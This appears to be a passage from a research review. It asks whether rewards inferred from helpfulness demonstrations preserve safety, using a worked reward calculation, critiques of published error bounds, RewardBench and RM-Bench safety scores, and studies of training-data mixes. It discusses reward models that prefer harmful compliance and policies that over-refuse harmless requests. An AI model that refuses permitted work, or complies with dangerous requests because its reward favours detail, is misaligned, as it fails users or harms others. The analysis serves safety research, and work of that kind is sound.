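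Adding dangerous prompts to a corpus that has none can help only if the answers are right, and adding more with compliant answers strengthens the wrong preference. A developer who checked coverage by counting dangerous prompts, without reading the answers, would therefore rate the more harmful corpus as better.

### Refusals that cancel

The reward may also learn almost nothing about dangerous requests even when the corpus contains many of them, each with a good refusal. This happens when the model that generates the contrast samples already refuses these requests as often as the demonstrator, and in much the same way, because the two terms of the update then cancel on average.

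Safety is most likely to go unlearned when training starts from a chat model that is already safe. The developer may see no problem, since the model refuses and the reward does nothing to change that. But the reward has not learned to favour refusals, because training found no difference between the model's refusals and the demonstrated ones. If training on harmless prompts meanwhile teaches the reward to favour long, detailed, compliant text, the refusals in the corpus do not counteract that.

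Drawing new contrast samples during training can fix this. Once the policy starts to comply with dangerous requests, the contrast samples include its compliant answers, and the demonstrated refusals begin to affect the inferred reward. Single-round RFT lacks this correction. IRFT has it, but only for prompts in the corpus, so the corpus must still contain dangerous requests.

Cancellation can also hide real errors when a reward is too simple. Suppose the corpus contains two questions from XSTest in equal numbers, one about killing a person and one about killing a Python process. The demonstrator refuses the first and answers the second, while the model does the opposite. Both refuse half the time, so a reward based only on whether an answer is a refusal has the same average for both, even though the model is wrong on every prompt. The reward can capture the difference only if it depends on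 the combination of refusal and type of request.

### A penalty on refusing that spreads

Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests, but the demonstrators in a helpfulness corpus almost never do. Training therefore treats each over-refusal as a contrast sample that ranks below a helpful answer, which lowers the score for refusing. Developers want this effect on harmless prompts.

A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update made for one prompt can change the scores for others. A refusal to answer a question about Python and a refusal to answer one about murder can have nearly identical wording, and an update that lowers the score of one may also lower the score of the other. Here too, a cautious starting model makes the problem worse, because the more often it refuses harmless questions, the more of these updates it causes.

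Rewards for other qualities can generalize along with penalties on refusing. Training rewards any quality that the demonstrations have more of than the contrast samples, such as detail, clear steps or a direct reply. Good instructions for making a poison have these qualities, and refusals usually lack them.

### A worked illustration

A small calculation can separate these effects. All of its numbers are invented. Describe each answer by three features: its level of detail d, from 0 to 1; f, which is 1 if the answer is a refusal and 0 otherwise; and g, which is 1 only if the answer is a refusal and the prompt is harmful. The reward is

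r = w₁d + w₂f + w₃g

and all three weights start at zero.

On benign prompts, the demonstrator never refuses and its answers have an average detail of 0.9. The model refuses 10% of these prompts and answers the rest with a detail of 0.6, so its averages are 0.54 for detail and 0.10 for refusal. On harmful prompts, the demonstrator always refuses and gives no detail. The model refuses 30% of these and complies with the rest at a detail of 0.6, so its averages are 0.42 for detail and 0.30 for refusal.

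With the step size and β both set to 1, the first training step sets each weight to the demonstrations' average for that feature minus the model's average. If a share p of the prompts is harmful, the weights become

w₁ = 0.36(1 − p) − 0.42p = 0.36 − 0.78p

w₂ = −0.10(1 − p) + 0.70p = −0.10 + 0.80p

w₃ = 0.70p

On a harmful prompt, a refusal scores w₂ + w₃ and a compliant answer with a detail of 0.9 scores 0.9w₁. The difference is 2.202p − 0.424, where p is the share of harmful prompts, so the refusal scores higher only if p is above about 19%. On a benign prompt, a helpful answer with the same detail leads a refusal by 0.424 − 1.502p, so the reward favours over-refusal once p passes about 28%. The reward ranks both pairs correctly only when p is between these two thresholds.

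Changing the assumptions one at a time shows what each failure contributes. A negative number means that the wrong answer scores higher.

| Training data | Lead of a refusal on a harmful prompt | Lead of a helpful answer on a benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful prompts | −0.42 | 0.42 |
| No harmful prompts, and a model that never over-refuses | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| 10% harmful prompts, all answered with a detail of 0.9 | −0.48 | 0.45 |
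| 10% harmful prompts, all refused by the demonstrator and by the model | −0.38 | 0.38 |
| 10% harmful prompts, all refused by the demonstrator and 30% by the model | −0.20 | 0.27 |
| 25% harmful prompts, refused in the same proportions | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 40% harmful prompts, refused in the same proportions | 0.46 | −0.18 |

With no harmful prompts, the reward for detail accounts for 0.324 of the refusal's deficit of 0.424, and the penalty on refusing accounts for the other 0.10. Correcting the model's over-refusal narrows the deficit but does not close it, because the reward still favours detailed answers over short ones. In the row where everyone refuses, a tenth of the corpus consists of perfect refusals, yet the result is only slightly better than with none.

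The reward needs the third feature to distinguish refusing a dangerous request from refusing a harmless one. Without it, a refusal leads on harmful prompts by −0.424 + 1.502p, and the helpful answer leads on benign prompts by the negative of that amount. The reward then gets at most one of the two pairs right, whatever the share of harmful prompts, so better data cannot fix the problem.

The 19% and 28% thresholds come from a single step with these particular numbers and are not estimates for real training. Passing the gap through log σ would halve all the weights in this first step without changing the thresholds. Repeating the step with the same contrast samples and the raw gap would only scale up the weights, so the thresholds would again stay the same.

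When training redraws its contrast samples, however, benign prompts stop changing the weights once the policy matches the demonstrators on them. Harmful prompts keep raising w₃ as long as the policy sometimes complies, so even a small share of them can eventually make the reward model rank refusal first. A flexible reward model that trains for long enough should therefore need a share of harmful prompts far below 19%. If there are no harmful prompts, w₃ never changes, however long training lasts.

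### What the published guarantees cover

Two of the papers on reward extraction prove bounds on how wrong the extracted reward can be. Each bound depends on how closely the language model matches the demonstrator, so its usefulness for safety depends on where the two have to match.

For the endogenous reward, Li and colleagues compare two probabilities that one answer beats another under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first computed from the true reward and the second from the extracted one. They prove that for any two answers to the same prompt, the probabilities differ by at most

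(αH / 2) · ε, where ε = max over s and a of | log π_E(a | s) − log π̂(a | s) |

Here H is the length of the answers in tokens, α is the temperature and π̂ is the trained language model. The error ε is the largest gap between the model's and the demonstrator's log-probabilities over all tokens a and states s.

That maximum includes the states that begin with a question about poison. Training minimises average error over the corpus, which does not limit the error on prompts outside it. Suppose the demonstrator would begin a harmful answer to such a question one time in a million, while the model does so one time in ten. The gap in log-probability is then about 11.5. With α = 1 and answers of 100 tokens, the bound is about 576, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

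Even to guarantee that the two probabilities differ by less than one half, ε would have to be below 0.01 in this example. The model would have to reproduce the demonstrator's probability for every token to within about 1%, in every state. The same ε appears in the paper's other main theorem, which says that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward makes errors grow with H rather than H². Both theorems assume that the model already resembles the demonstrator on dangerous prompts, and neither gives a reason to expect this from a corpus without such prompts.

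The bound for the log-ratio reward has almost the opposite weakness. Li and colleagues measure the mismatch by occupancy, which is how often a policy reaches each state and chooses each token there. They prove that

‖r̂ − r*‖ ≤ (1 / μ) · ‖ρ_π − ρ_E‖

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancies of the model and the demonstrator, r* is the reward at the solution of the IRL problem, and r̂ is the reward that best separates the demonstrator from the current model. The number μ describes how sharply a penalty on the reward curves upwards.

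Every answer starts from a prompt in the corpus. If no prompt asks about poison, neither policy reaches the states after such a question, so the difference there is zero, whatever the model would have written. Rare prompts also add little to the total mismatch. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, answers are 100 tokens long, and the model always complies where the demonstrator always refuses. Measured as the sum of absolute differences, the mismatch from this complete failure is at most 0.02 out of a possible 200.

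The theorem also requires a penalty on the reward, but the same paper's proof that supervised fine-tuning is a form of IRL assumes there is no penalty. The two results therefore do not apply to the same reward. As the penalty weakens, μ approaches zero and the bound grows without limit.

r* is also an odd target. According to the proof, the occupancies of the model and the demonstrator match at the solution, so the slope of the penalty is zero there. With a squared penalty, the simplest kind that qualifies, r* is then zero for every token. Being close to such a reward is no evidence of being able to rank a refusal above a recipe for poison.

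Another result in the paper does connect the extracted reward to the true one. If training raises the total extracted reward by m, the total true reward rises by at least m − 2H · ‖r − r̂‖, where ‖r − r̂‖ is the largest error on any token in any state. This is again a worst case over all states, including those the corpus never reaches. The experiments don't show how the extracted reward performs in those states, because reinforcement learning reused the prompts from fine-tuning and all four evaluations measured instruction following, not safety.

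### What pretraining may contribute

The discussion so far has assumed that a reward model has no information about prompts missing from the corpus, apart from what carries over from benign prompts. But a real reward model usually starts as a language model, and its pretraining text contained a great deal about poison, murder and why people object to them. It may therefore start reward learning with a usable notion of harm. If so, a modest amount of training on good answers might be enough for it to give low scores to harmful text in general.

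The clearest account of how this could work comes from Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They compare implicit rewards with explicit ones, which add a final linear layer to a language model. This layer converts the model's hidden representation of a prompt and answer, a long list of numbers written h(x, y), into a score. If training changes only this layer, one step on a winning answer y⁺ and a losing answer y⁻ changes the reward of any other answer ȳ, to any other prompt x̄, in proportion to

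h(x̄, ȳ) · [ h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ]

The dot is an inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. An answer therefore scores higher if its representation is more like the winner's than the loser's, even if it shares no words with either. Because hidden representations capture much of a text's meaning, this type of reward can generalise to answers with similar meanings.

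The three-feature reward in the illustration follows the same rule, with d, f and g in place of the hidden representation. Pretraining could plausibly supply something like the third feature, because a capable language model represents the difference between dangerous and harmless requests. But the sign and size of that feature's weight depend on how the demonstrations differ from the contrast samples. If they differ on benign prompts mostly in detail and willingness to answer, the representation can encode harm without this affecting the score.

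A weak starting model could make the inferred reward more likely to capture safety. Such a model may give reckless or abusive answers even to harmless questions, such as advice to clean a bathroom by mixing bleach with ammonia. The reward would score these answers below sensible demonstrations, and the resulting penalty on dangerous advice could carry over to questions about poison. Experiments would be needed to show whether this happens often enough to outweigh a penalty on refusing.

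Some results favour the optimistic view. On held-out data from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, Li and colleagues found that models trained with RFT and IRFT gave preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones, even though they were trained without rejected answers. Models trained on the same demonstrations with supervised fine-tuning gave rejected answers the higher probability. But people had chosen those demonstrations partly for harmlessness, so the test doesn't show how much pretraining contributed.

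The endogenous reward scored 91.2% on the safety portion of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward scores the better of two answers higher. So a reward can distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones well without training on preference pairs of its own. However, this reward came from an instruction-tuned chat model, which may have learned to refuse after pretraining.

Implicit rewards are less promising than explicit ones for learning notions of harm. Razin and colleagues gave models statements and wrote four responses expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement. They then trained explicit and implicit rewards, starting from the same four small language models, to prefer agreement. Both types ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit rewards still got every comparison right, while the implicit ones got only about 2% right.

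A score of 2% is far worse than guessing, and it means the implicit rewards reversed the preference for almost every paraphrase. An implicit reward depends on token probabilities, and tokens compete for the same place in a sentence. Making one expression of agreement more probable can therefore make another less probable, even though they mean the same thing. The researchers prove that, in a simplified setting with one-token answers and fixed hidden representations, an implicit reward ranks unseen answers no better than chance.

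This dependence on wording could make a penalty on refusing spread further. Refusals tend to open with the same few stock phrases, whether the request is harmless or dangerous. If training on harmless prompts lowers the implicit reward of "I'm sorry, but I can't", that phrase is likely to lose reward after a dangerous request too. An unusually worded refusal might escape the penalty or even gain from it, as the paraphrases of losing answers did in the experiment. This is an inference, because the experiment did not test refusals.

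The evidence also comes from preference pairs rather than demonstrations. SPIN and IRFT use the same form of reward and nearly the same loss, with a contrast sample as the rejected response, so there is good reason to expect a similar weakness. The log-ratio and endogenous rewards also depend on token probabilities, but they come from plain likelihood training, where the analysis applies less directly.

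Larger experiments with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters had more mixed results. After training on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference pairs, explicit rewards picked the better answer 75% of the time on new examples from the same source, compared with 65% for implicit rewards. Explicit rewards also did better on paraphrased and translated answers, by 67% to 60%. But on maths and code, which were further from the training data, implicit rewards did better, by 72% to 62%. Moving from harmless conversations to dangerous requests changes both the subject and the wording, so it is not obvious which of these results is the better guide to that change. The tests on new subjects did not include dangerous requests.

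## What do reward benchmark category scores show?

Researchers can test directly whether a reward ranks a refusal above a harmful answer. They collect prompts that each have one good and one bad answer, score both answers with the reward, and count how often the good one scores higher. Reward benchmarks do this for several categories, usually including chat, reasoning and safety. If a reward inferred from helpfulness demonstrations fails to capture safety preferences, it should do well on chat and badly on dangerous prompts, where the good answer is a refusal.

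The published scores only partly show whether safety preferences disappear when rewards are inferred from helpfulness demonstrations. Safety categories combine dangerous prompts with harmless ones, so their averages can be misleading, and the most relevant comparison used preference pairs as well as demonstrations.

### How RewardBench computes a safety score

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which became a widely used test for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and accuracy is the percentage of items where the chosen answer scores higher. Random scoring gets about 50%. The benchmark also covers language models trained with DPO, using their implicit rewards as the scores.

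The safety category has 740 items in five subsets.

| Subset | Items | Answer that should win |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, dangerous | 100 | Refusal |
| Refusals, offensive | 100 | Refusal |
| XSTest, should refuse | 154 | Refusal |
| Do-Not-Answer | 136 | Refusal |
| XSTest, should respond | 250 | Helpful answer |

The last subset uses the safe prompts from XSTest, such as the question about killing a Python process. It is the only subset where a reward loses points for always scoring the refusal higher. The other four subsets contain 490 items, so such a reward would get 66% overall, 16 points above random scoring, without taking the request into account. A reward that always scored the other answer higher would also ignore the request, but would get 34%.

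The published averages favor refusal even more than this. Lambert and colleagues describe the safety score as an average over prompts, which should give each subset a weight equal to its size. But their averages match their subset scores only if you swap the two XSTest sizes, using 250 for "should refuse" and 154 for "should respond". This looks like an error, because XSTest has only 200 unsafe prompts. With the swapped weights, a reward that always prefers refusal scores 79% and one that never does scores 21%. The swap doesn't affect the scores for individual subsets.

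### Rewards that nearly always or rarely prefer refusal

The table below shows percentage scores for nine of the rewards that Lambert and colleagues tested. The first score column combines the four should-refuse subsets, and the last gives the average, recalculated using the subset sizes listed above.

| Reward | Should refuse | Should respond | Published safety average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
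| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92 | 87 | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 85 | 94 | 88.2 | 87.7 |
| Beaver 7B cost model | 93 | 35 | 81.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 86 | 42 | 76.3 | 71.2 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 78 | 17 | 66.1 | 57.0 |
| Matter-0.1-7B-boost | 58 | 97 | 66.3 | 71.4 |
| UltraRM-13B | 42 | 94 | 56.0 | 59.9 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 41 | 92 | 52.9 | 58.2 |
| Beaver 7B reward model | 17 | 79 | 29.4 | 37.6 |

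Lambert and colleagues describe three patterns. Some rewards, such as ArmoRM and Starling-RM-34B, mostly score refusals higher for dangerous requests and answers higher for harmless ones. Others, including the Qwen chat models, tend to score refusals higher whatever the request. UltraRM and Zephyr-7B-Gemma tend to score compliance higher, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety.

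These are only tendencies. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat still prefers the helpful answer on 42% of the harmless prompts, and UltraRM prefers the refusal on 42% of the dangerous ones.

Reward models with almost the same average safety score can have very different refusal patterns. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and Matter-0.1-7B-boost have published safety scores of 66.1% and 66.3%, but the Qwen model scores a refusal higher on 83% of harmless prompts, and the Matter model does so on only 3%. Training a policy on one of these rewards would have very different effects from training it on the other.

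UltraRM and Zephyr-7B-Gemma score well on harmless prompts and poorly on dangerous ones, which is the pattern the safety-loss hypothesis predicts for helpfulness demonstrations. But both learned from preference pairs, and Zephyr's came from UltraFeedback, which also supplied the pairs for AIHF. A reward can therefore discriminate poorly on safety even when its training data include comparisons, so the choice of data is a plausible cause whatever the inference method.

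PKU-Alignment's two Beaver models are an extreme case. On the dangerous-refusals subset, the reward model ranks the refusal first on 3 of 100 prompts, and the cost model does so on 99. The scores suggest that the reward model measures helpfulness and the cost model measures harm. Lambert and colleagues caution that RewardBench may be unfair to rewards meant to work alongside a separate safety classifier. The Beaver reward model's low score is therefore not evidence that the full system is unsafe, but it matters when researchers use that model alone to judge other methods, as some of the work on demonstrations did.

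Scores can also differ between models trained on the same data. Lambert and colleagues tested three Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all trained with DPO on the same data. The models ranked the refusal first on 68%, 73% and 81% of the should-refuse items respectively, while their accuracy on harmless prompts stayed close to 90%. This fits the idea that a more capable pretrained model starts reward learning with a better notion of harm. The Qwen1.5 chat models don't show the same trend. Their safety averages were 74.8% at 7 billion parameters, 76.3% at 14 billion and 72.0% at 72 billion.

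All of these scores date from 2024, so they help readers interpret the benchmark but don't show how good current reward models are. The benchmark also has limits, which its authors acknowledge. They built most of the pairs semi-automatically and then checked them by hand, and they had not established whether a higher score leads to a better policy after training.

### How RM-Bench controls for style

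Benchmarks before *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) often took the good answer from a strong language model and the bad one from a weak model, so a reward could score well by favouring the stronger model's style. To address this, *RM-Bench* tests whether a reward still scores the better answer higher when the worse one is longer or better formatted.

The benchmark's safety category has 441 prompts. For the 157 harmless prompts, taken from XSTest, GPT-4o wrote the helpful answer. The researchers then used a system prompt to make GPT-4o overcautious and took its refusal as the rejected answer. For the 284 harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusal, and an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the harmful answer.

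Every answer comes in three styles: a short summary, detailed plain text and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Comparing each version of the chosen answer with each version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy covers the three in which both answers have the same style. "Easy" accuracy covers the three in which the chosen answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy covers the three in which the rejected answer does.

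This design largely rules out length as an explanation for a high score. In the safety category, the short answers average 25 tokens when chosen and 29 when rejected, and the Markdown versions average 385 and 438. A reward that always scored the shorter answer higher would get the three hard comparisons right and the three easy ones wrong. Even if it got every normal comparison right, it would score only 67%.

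A bigger problem is that, on harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the good answer and a different model wrote the bad one. RM-Bench was meant to avoid this kind of mismatch. A reward could get a high safety score without detecting harm if it scored text that reads like GPT-4o's higher on these prompts and the more helpful answer higher on harmless prompts, where GPT-4o wrote both. The risk is smaller for the short and plain-text versions, because GPT-4o rewrote both answers to produce them.

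Rewards score much higher on the safety category than on the technical ones. The 20 best rewards in the original paper scored between 79% and 96% on safety, so a safety score of 85% is unremarkable on this benchmark. The same rewards scored about 50% to 71% on maths and code. Liu and colleagues point out that the two answers to a safety prompt differ sharply, since one refuses and the other contains harmful information, whereas a wrong solution to a maths problem can look very similar to a correct one.

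Liu and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's benchmark scores predict how well a policy performs after training on its reward. They used four reward models, trained on different preference datasets, and tested the resulting policies on maths, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench (p = 0.07) and 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). Neither correlation is statistically significant, and the comparison covers only four reward models, so it gives weak support for using either benchmark to predict a policy's behaviour.

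### What happened when demonstrations were added to preference pairs

The most relevant published comparison is in the AIHF paper by Li and colleagues, who derived three rewards from a supervised fine-tuned Mistral 7B model. The standard reward was trained on UltraFeedback preference pairs. The AIHF reward was trained on the same pairs plus UltraChat demonstrations. The third was the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO. The three rewards' RewardBench scores, in per cent, were as follows.

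| Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | about 37 | 55.92 | 64.14 | 47.33 | 51.21 |
| Standard | 95.11 | 56.58 | 63.69 | 69.22 | 71.15 |
| AIHF | 94.41 | 55.37 | 63.98 | 76.75 | 72.63 |

Chat Hard contains trick questions and subtly different answers. The DPO chat score is calculated from the row's average, the simple mean of the four categories.

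Adding demonstrations left the safety score essentially unchanged. The AIHF reward scored 0.29 points higher than the standard reward (about two of the 740 test items) and 0.16 points lower than the DPO reward (about one item). A score near 64% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so neither difference is meaningful. The only large change from the standard reward was a 7.5-point gain on reasoning, while Chat fell by 0.7 points and Chat Hard by 1.2.

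The DPO row is a doubtful baseline because its chat score of 37% is well below chance. Lambert and colleagues measured 95.3% for Zephyr-7B-beta, another Mistral model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. They also found that using the wrong reference model can reduce a DPO reward to roughly random performance, though it is unclear whether something similar happened here. The comparison with the standard reward is more reliable.

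This result counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training a reward on many helpfulness demonstrations makes it penalise refusals. The AIHF reward was trained on about three times as many demonstrations as preference pairs, and its safety score did not drop. It could have dropped, because a reward that never ranked a refusal higher would have scored about 21%.

The stable average could mask a small loss on dangerous prompts offset by a gain on harmless ones, but a large loss seems unlikely. Zephyr-7B-beta, which had a similar safety average of 61.0%, already ranked the helpful answer first on 97.6% of the harmless prompts. If the standard reward performed similarly on those prompts, it had almost no room to improve there. Li and colleagues reported only the category average, so this can't be confirmed.

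The experiment is a weak test of what demonstrations do on their own. Both rewards were trained on the same preference pairs, which may have kept the safety score steady. The weight on the demonstrations may also have been very small. Li and colleagues tried weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 for Direct AIHF, a simplified variant that trains the policy without a separate reward model, and used the smallest in their main comparison. If the AIHF reward had a similar weight, the 208,000 demonstrations could have had little influence on how it ranked refusals.

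All three rewards scored about 64%, below the 79% that a reward that always prefers refusal would get under the published weights. The standard reward was already poor at judging safety before any demonstrations were added, so the experiment could not show whether demonstrations erode a well-learned safety preference. The comparison also has no reward trained on UltraChat alone, the most relevant case here.

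### The endogenous reward's high safety score

The endogenous reward did well on RM-Bench. Li and colleagues extracted it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with rewards trained on preferences and with other ways of using the same Qwen model as a judge. The table shows selected results in per cent.

| Reward | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 |
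| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 |
| Generative Verifier, same Qwen model | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 |
| GenRM-Pairwise, same Qwen model | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 |

Skywork and Nemotron are reward models trained on preferences. Generative Verifier uses the Qwen model's probability of answering "Yes" as the score, while GenRM-Pairwise prompts the model to compare two answers.

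The endogenous reward scores 15.2 points higher than Skywork on chat and 4.5 points lower on safety. These differences are poor evidence for the predicted pattern of strong helpfulness and weaker safety, even though they resemble it, because the endogenous reward still beat Nemotron on safety and its score of 91.2% is high compared with the others in the table.

Such a high average also limits how badly a reward can do on either kind of prompt. If all 441 prompts count equally, an overall error rate of 8.8% means the reward was correct on at least 75% of comparisons for harmless prompts and at least 86% for harmful ones. If the two subsets count equally instead, it was correct on at least 82% for each. A reward that always prefers refusal therefore can't average 91% on RM-Bench, although it can average 66% on RewardBench.

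However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may have learned to refuse during post-training, so this is not a test of a helpfulness-only corpus. Three other judges that used the same model scored between 75.5% and 86.4% on safety. The most likely explanation is that the model could already distinguish safe answers from harmful ones, and that several methods can elicit this ability.

RewardBench gives a reason to doubt that the result would carry over to other models. Lambert and colleagues scored 14 models trained with preference data, first using the usual log-ratio against a reference model and then using the trained model's probabilities alone. The second method is close to the endogenous reward, since both rank answers by the probability the model assigns them. Dropping the reference model lowered the safety score of all 14 models, by 10 to 49 points.

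These drops suggest that a model's own probabilities do not always preserve its caution. The last stage of these models' training used preference data, so the log-ratio could pick up any safety preference learned from that data. The raw probability also depends on how predictable the wording is, and a fluent harmful answer can be more predictable than an unfamiliar refusal. Lambert and colleagues note several ways to adjust the probabilities for length, so the size of the drop may depend on which one is used.

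Across all four categories, the endogenous reward scored 86.9% on easy comparisons and 49.4% on hard ones, so it leaned towards longer, more elaborate answers. This is puzzling because a plain sum of log-probabilities should favour short answers, which would raise hard accuracy and lower easy accuracy. Something in the set-up must have outweighed the length penalty.

One possible influence on these scores is the instruction the model receives before it scores an answer. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave the Qwen model system prompts for four fields and tested the resulting rewards on preference pairs from each. On academic pairs, accuracy was 77% with the academic prompt and 30% with the entertainment prompt. If an instruction can change accuracy that much, a safety score may partly reflect how the task was described.

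The published figures also contain a small inconsistency. On RM-Bench, the mean of the four category scores should equal the mean of the easy, normal and hard scores, as it does for Skywork at 70.1%. For the endogenous reward, these means are 71.5% and 70.2%. This 1.3-point gap is too small to change the conclusion about safety, but it is larger than the 0.1-point lead over Skywork that the paper uses to claim the best average for the endogenous reward.

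### What the other experiments measured

Most tests of the demonstration-based methods evaluated the trained policy, not the reward's rankings, and they rarely measured refusal. In the smaller AIHF experiments, Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and scored the policies' answers with version 3.0 of the Beaver reward model. With 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 preference pairs, AIHF averaged 1.19 and the standard pipeline 0.90. SPIN, which used only the demonstrations, averaged 0.63.

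These scores can't establish that a policy is safe. RewardBench tested version 1.0 of the Beaver reward model, which preferred the harmful answer on 83% of the should-refuse items. If version 3.0 behaves similarly, a policy could raise its score by complying with dangerous requests, such as those in Anthropic's dataset. A policy with a higher score could then be safer, less safe or equally safe.

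The six tests of the 7-billion-parameter policies covered commonsense reasoning, general knowledge, school maths and the tendency to repeat common falsehoods. The average score was 59.5% for the starting model, 60.4% with SPIN and 64.8% with AIHF. None of the tests measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests or answers harmless ones that sound dangerous.

The evidence for the other rewards has similar gaps. The evaluation of RFT also relied on a Beaver reward model and capability tests, and the four evaluations of the log-ratio reward measured instruction following. Li and colleagues tested reinforcement learning with the endogenous reward by training a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose average on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. This experiment did not test how the policy would respond to a dangerous request.

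### The experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would train a reward only on helpfulness demonstrations and report its should-refuse and should-respond scores separately. The demonstrations could come from UltraChat, with dangerous requests and refusals removed. The starting model should be pretrained but not chat-tuned, so that any safety preference could not come from earlier training to refuse. Repeating the experiment with a chat model would show how much that earlier training contributes.

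SPIN and IRFT would make especially good tests because any preference their implicit rewards develop for refusing or complying must come from the training. The model and its reference start out identical, so the implicit reward initially gives every answer to a prompt the same score. RFT's separate reward model would be a useful comparison because it can draw more directly on the meaning of an answer.

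Two more rewards would help identify the cause of any failure. One would learn from preference pairs on the same harmless prompts. If it ranked refusals as badly as the demonstration-based reward, the problem would lie mainly in the choice of prompts, not the inference method. The other would learn from the original demonstrations plus some dangerous requests with good refusals. If its should-refuse score rose and its score on harmless prompts did not fall, the likely cause would be the lack of dangerous requests in the original demonstrations.

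RewardBench has enough should-refuse items for this purpose. With 490 of them, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 2.3 points, so a difference of ten points between two rewards would be unlikely to come from sampling error. Researchers would still need to repeat the training several times, because two runs on the same data can produce different rewards.

The hypothesis predicts a result like UltraRM's, with a high score on harmless prompts and a score near or below chance on dangerous ones. If a reward model trained from a model with no chat tuning scored high on both, that would be strong evidence that pretraining teaches enough about harm for helpfulness demonstrations to bring it out.

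## How does the mix of training data change safety scores?

Nobody appears to have run that experiment, but researchers have often changed the number or kind of safety examples in a training set and measured the effect. Most fine-tuned a policy and counted its refusals, and only a few tested a reward. The policy results are most directly relevant to the endogenous reward, which ranks answers by the model's own probabilities. They are only indirect evidence about a separate reward model like RFT's.

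### What the common corpora contain

The methods described so far used UltraChat, Open-Orca, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Published counts of refusals and dangerous prompts in these datasets are hard to find, so the label "helpfulness demonstrations" for UltraChat is based on its stated purpose rather than a measured share of refusals.

In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) came closest to an audit by searching public instruction and preference datasets for refusals. They started from a few known refusals, looked for answers with a similar meaning, had a language model check the candidates, and repeated the search with the enlarged set. They released more than 8,600 labelled examples. The search finds refusals but does not estimate how common they are in each corpus.

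Their labels separate things a model should not do, such as revealing private information, from things it cannot do, such as drawing a picture or reporting on events after its training ended. A corpus can therefore contain hundreds of refusals, none of which involve danger. Counting refusals would overstate how much safety data it contains, and a filter that deletes every answer containing "I can't" would remove both kinds of refusal.

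Refusals are rare in real conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that they made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, two public logs of chatbot conversations. Both logs include risky requests, so unfiltered demonstrations drawn from them could include some compliant answers to dangerous prompts.

Preference pairs may not supply the safety information that demonstrations lack. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compares chosen and rejected answers in human preference data and finds that refusals are only weakly associated with either group, although toxic answers are rejected somewhat more often. Annotators may have ignored whether an answer was a refusal, or they may have favoured refusals on dangerous prompts and rejected them on harmless ones, so that the two effects cancelled in the average.

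### How many safety examples are enough?

According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) found that making about 5% of the fine-tuning examples refusals was often enough for a policy to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. That 5% share is far below the 19% threshold in the one-step illustration, as one would expect of a flexible model that trains for longer.

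*Refuse without Refusal* reports that in a sample of 256 examples from the dataset, most refusals gave a reason. A reward that favours detail would penalise these less than refusals that give no reason.

The effect of a fixed number of refusals depends on the data around them. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) fine-tuned policies on 4,000 harmful requests with safe answers, plus between 4,000 and 20,000 general examples from Open-Orca. As general data was added, the share of safety examples fell from 50% to about 17%. This protected the models' other abilities but reduced the gain in safety.

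Raising the share of safety examples can also make a policy less useful. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports tests of policies built from Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. As the share rose, the policies gave fewer harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, but their answers overlapped less with reference answers. At very high shares, safety stopped improving and the loss of usefulness became noticeable.

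*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a related mistake, in which the developers of a small Brazilian Portuguese model added refusals without adding any other data. They raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465, so general data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and the policy's over-refusal rate nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion of general data fixed most of this, but the policy still refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis until the developers gave extra weight to examples of that kind. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the test used during development had only 34 prompts for over-refusal.

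*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes a more systematic search for the right proportion. The researchers combined 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with between 600 and 1,400 examples meant to prevent over-refusal. They chose 1,200 of each after measuring the policy's unsafe answers and over-refusals on a validation set. This even split is far from Bianchi and colleagues' 5%, which suggests that no single proportion suits every starting model and dataset.

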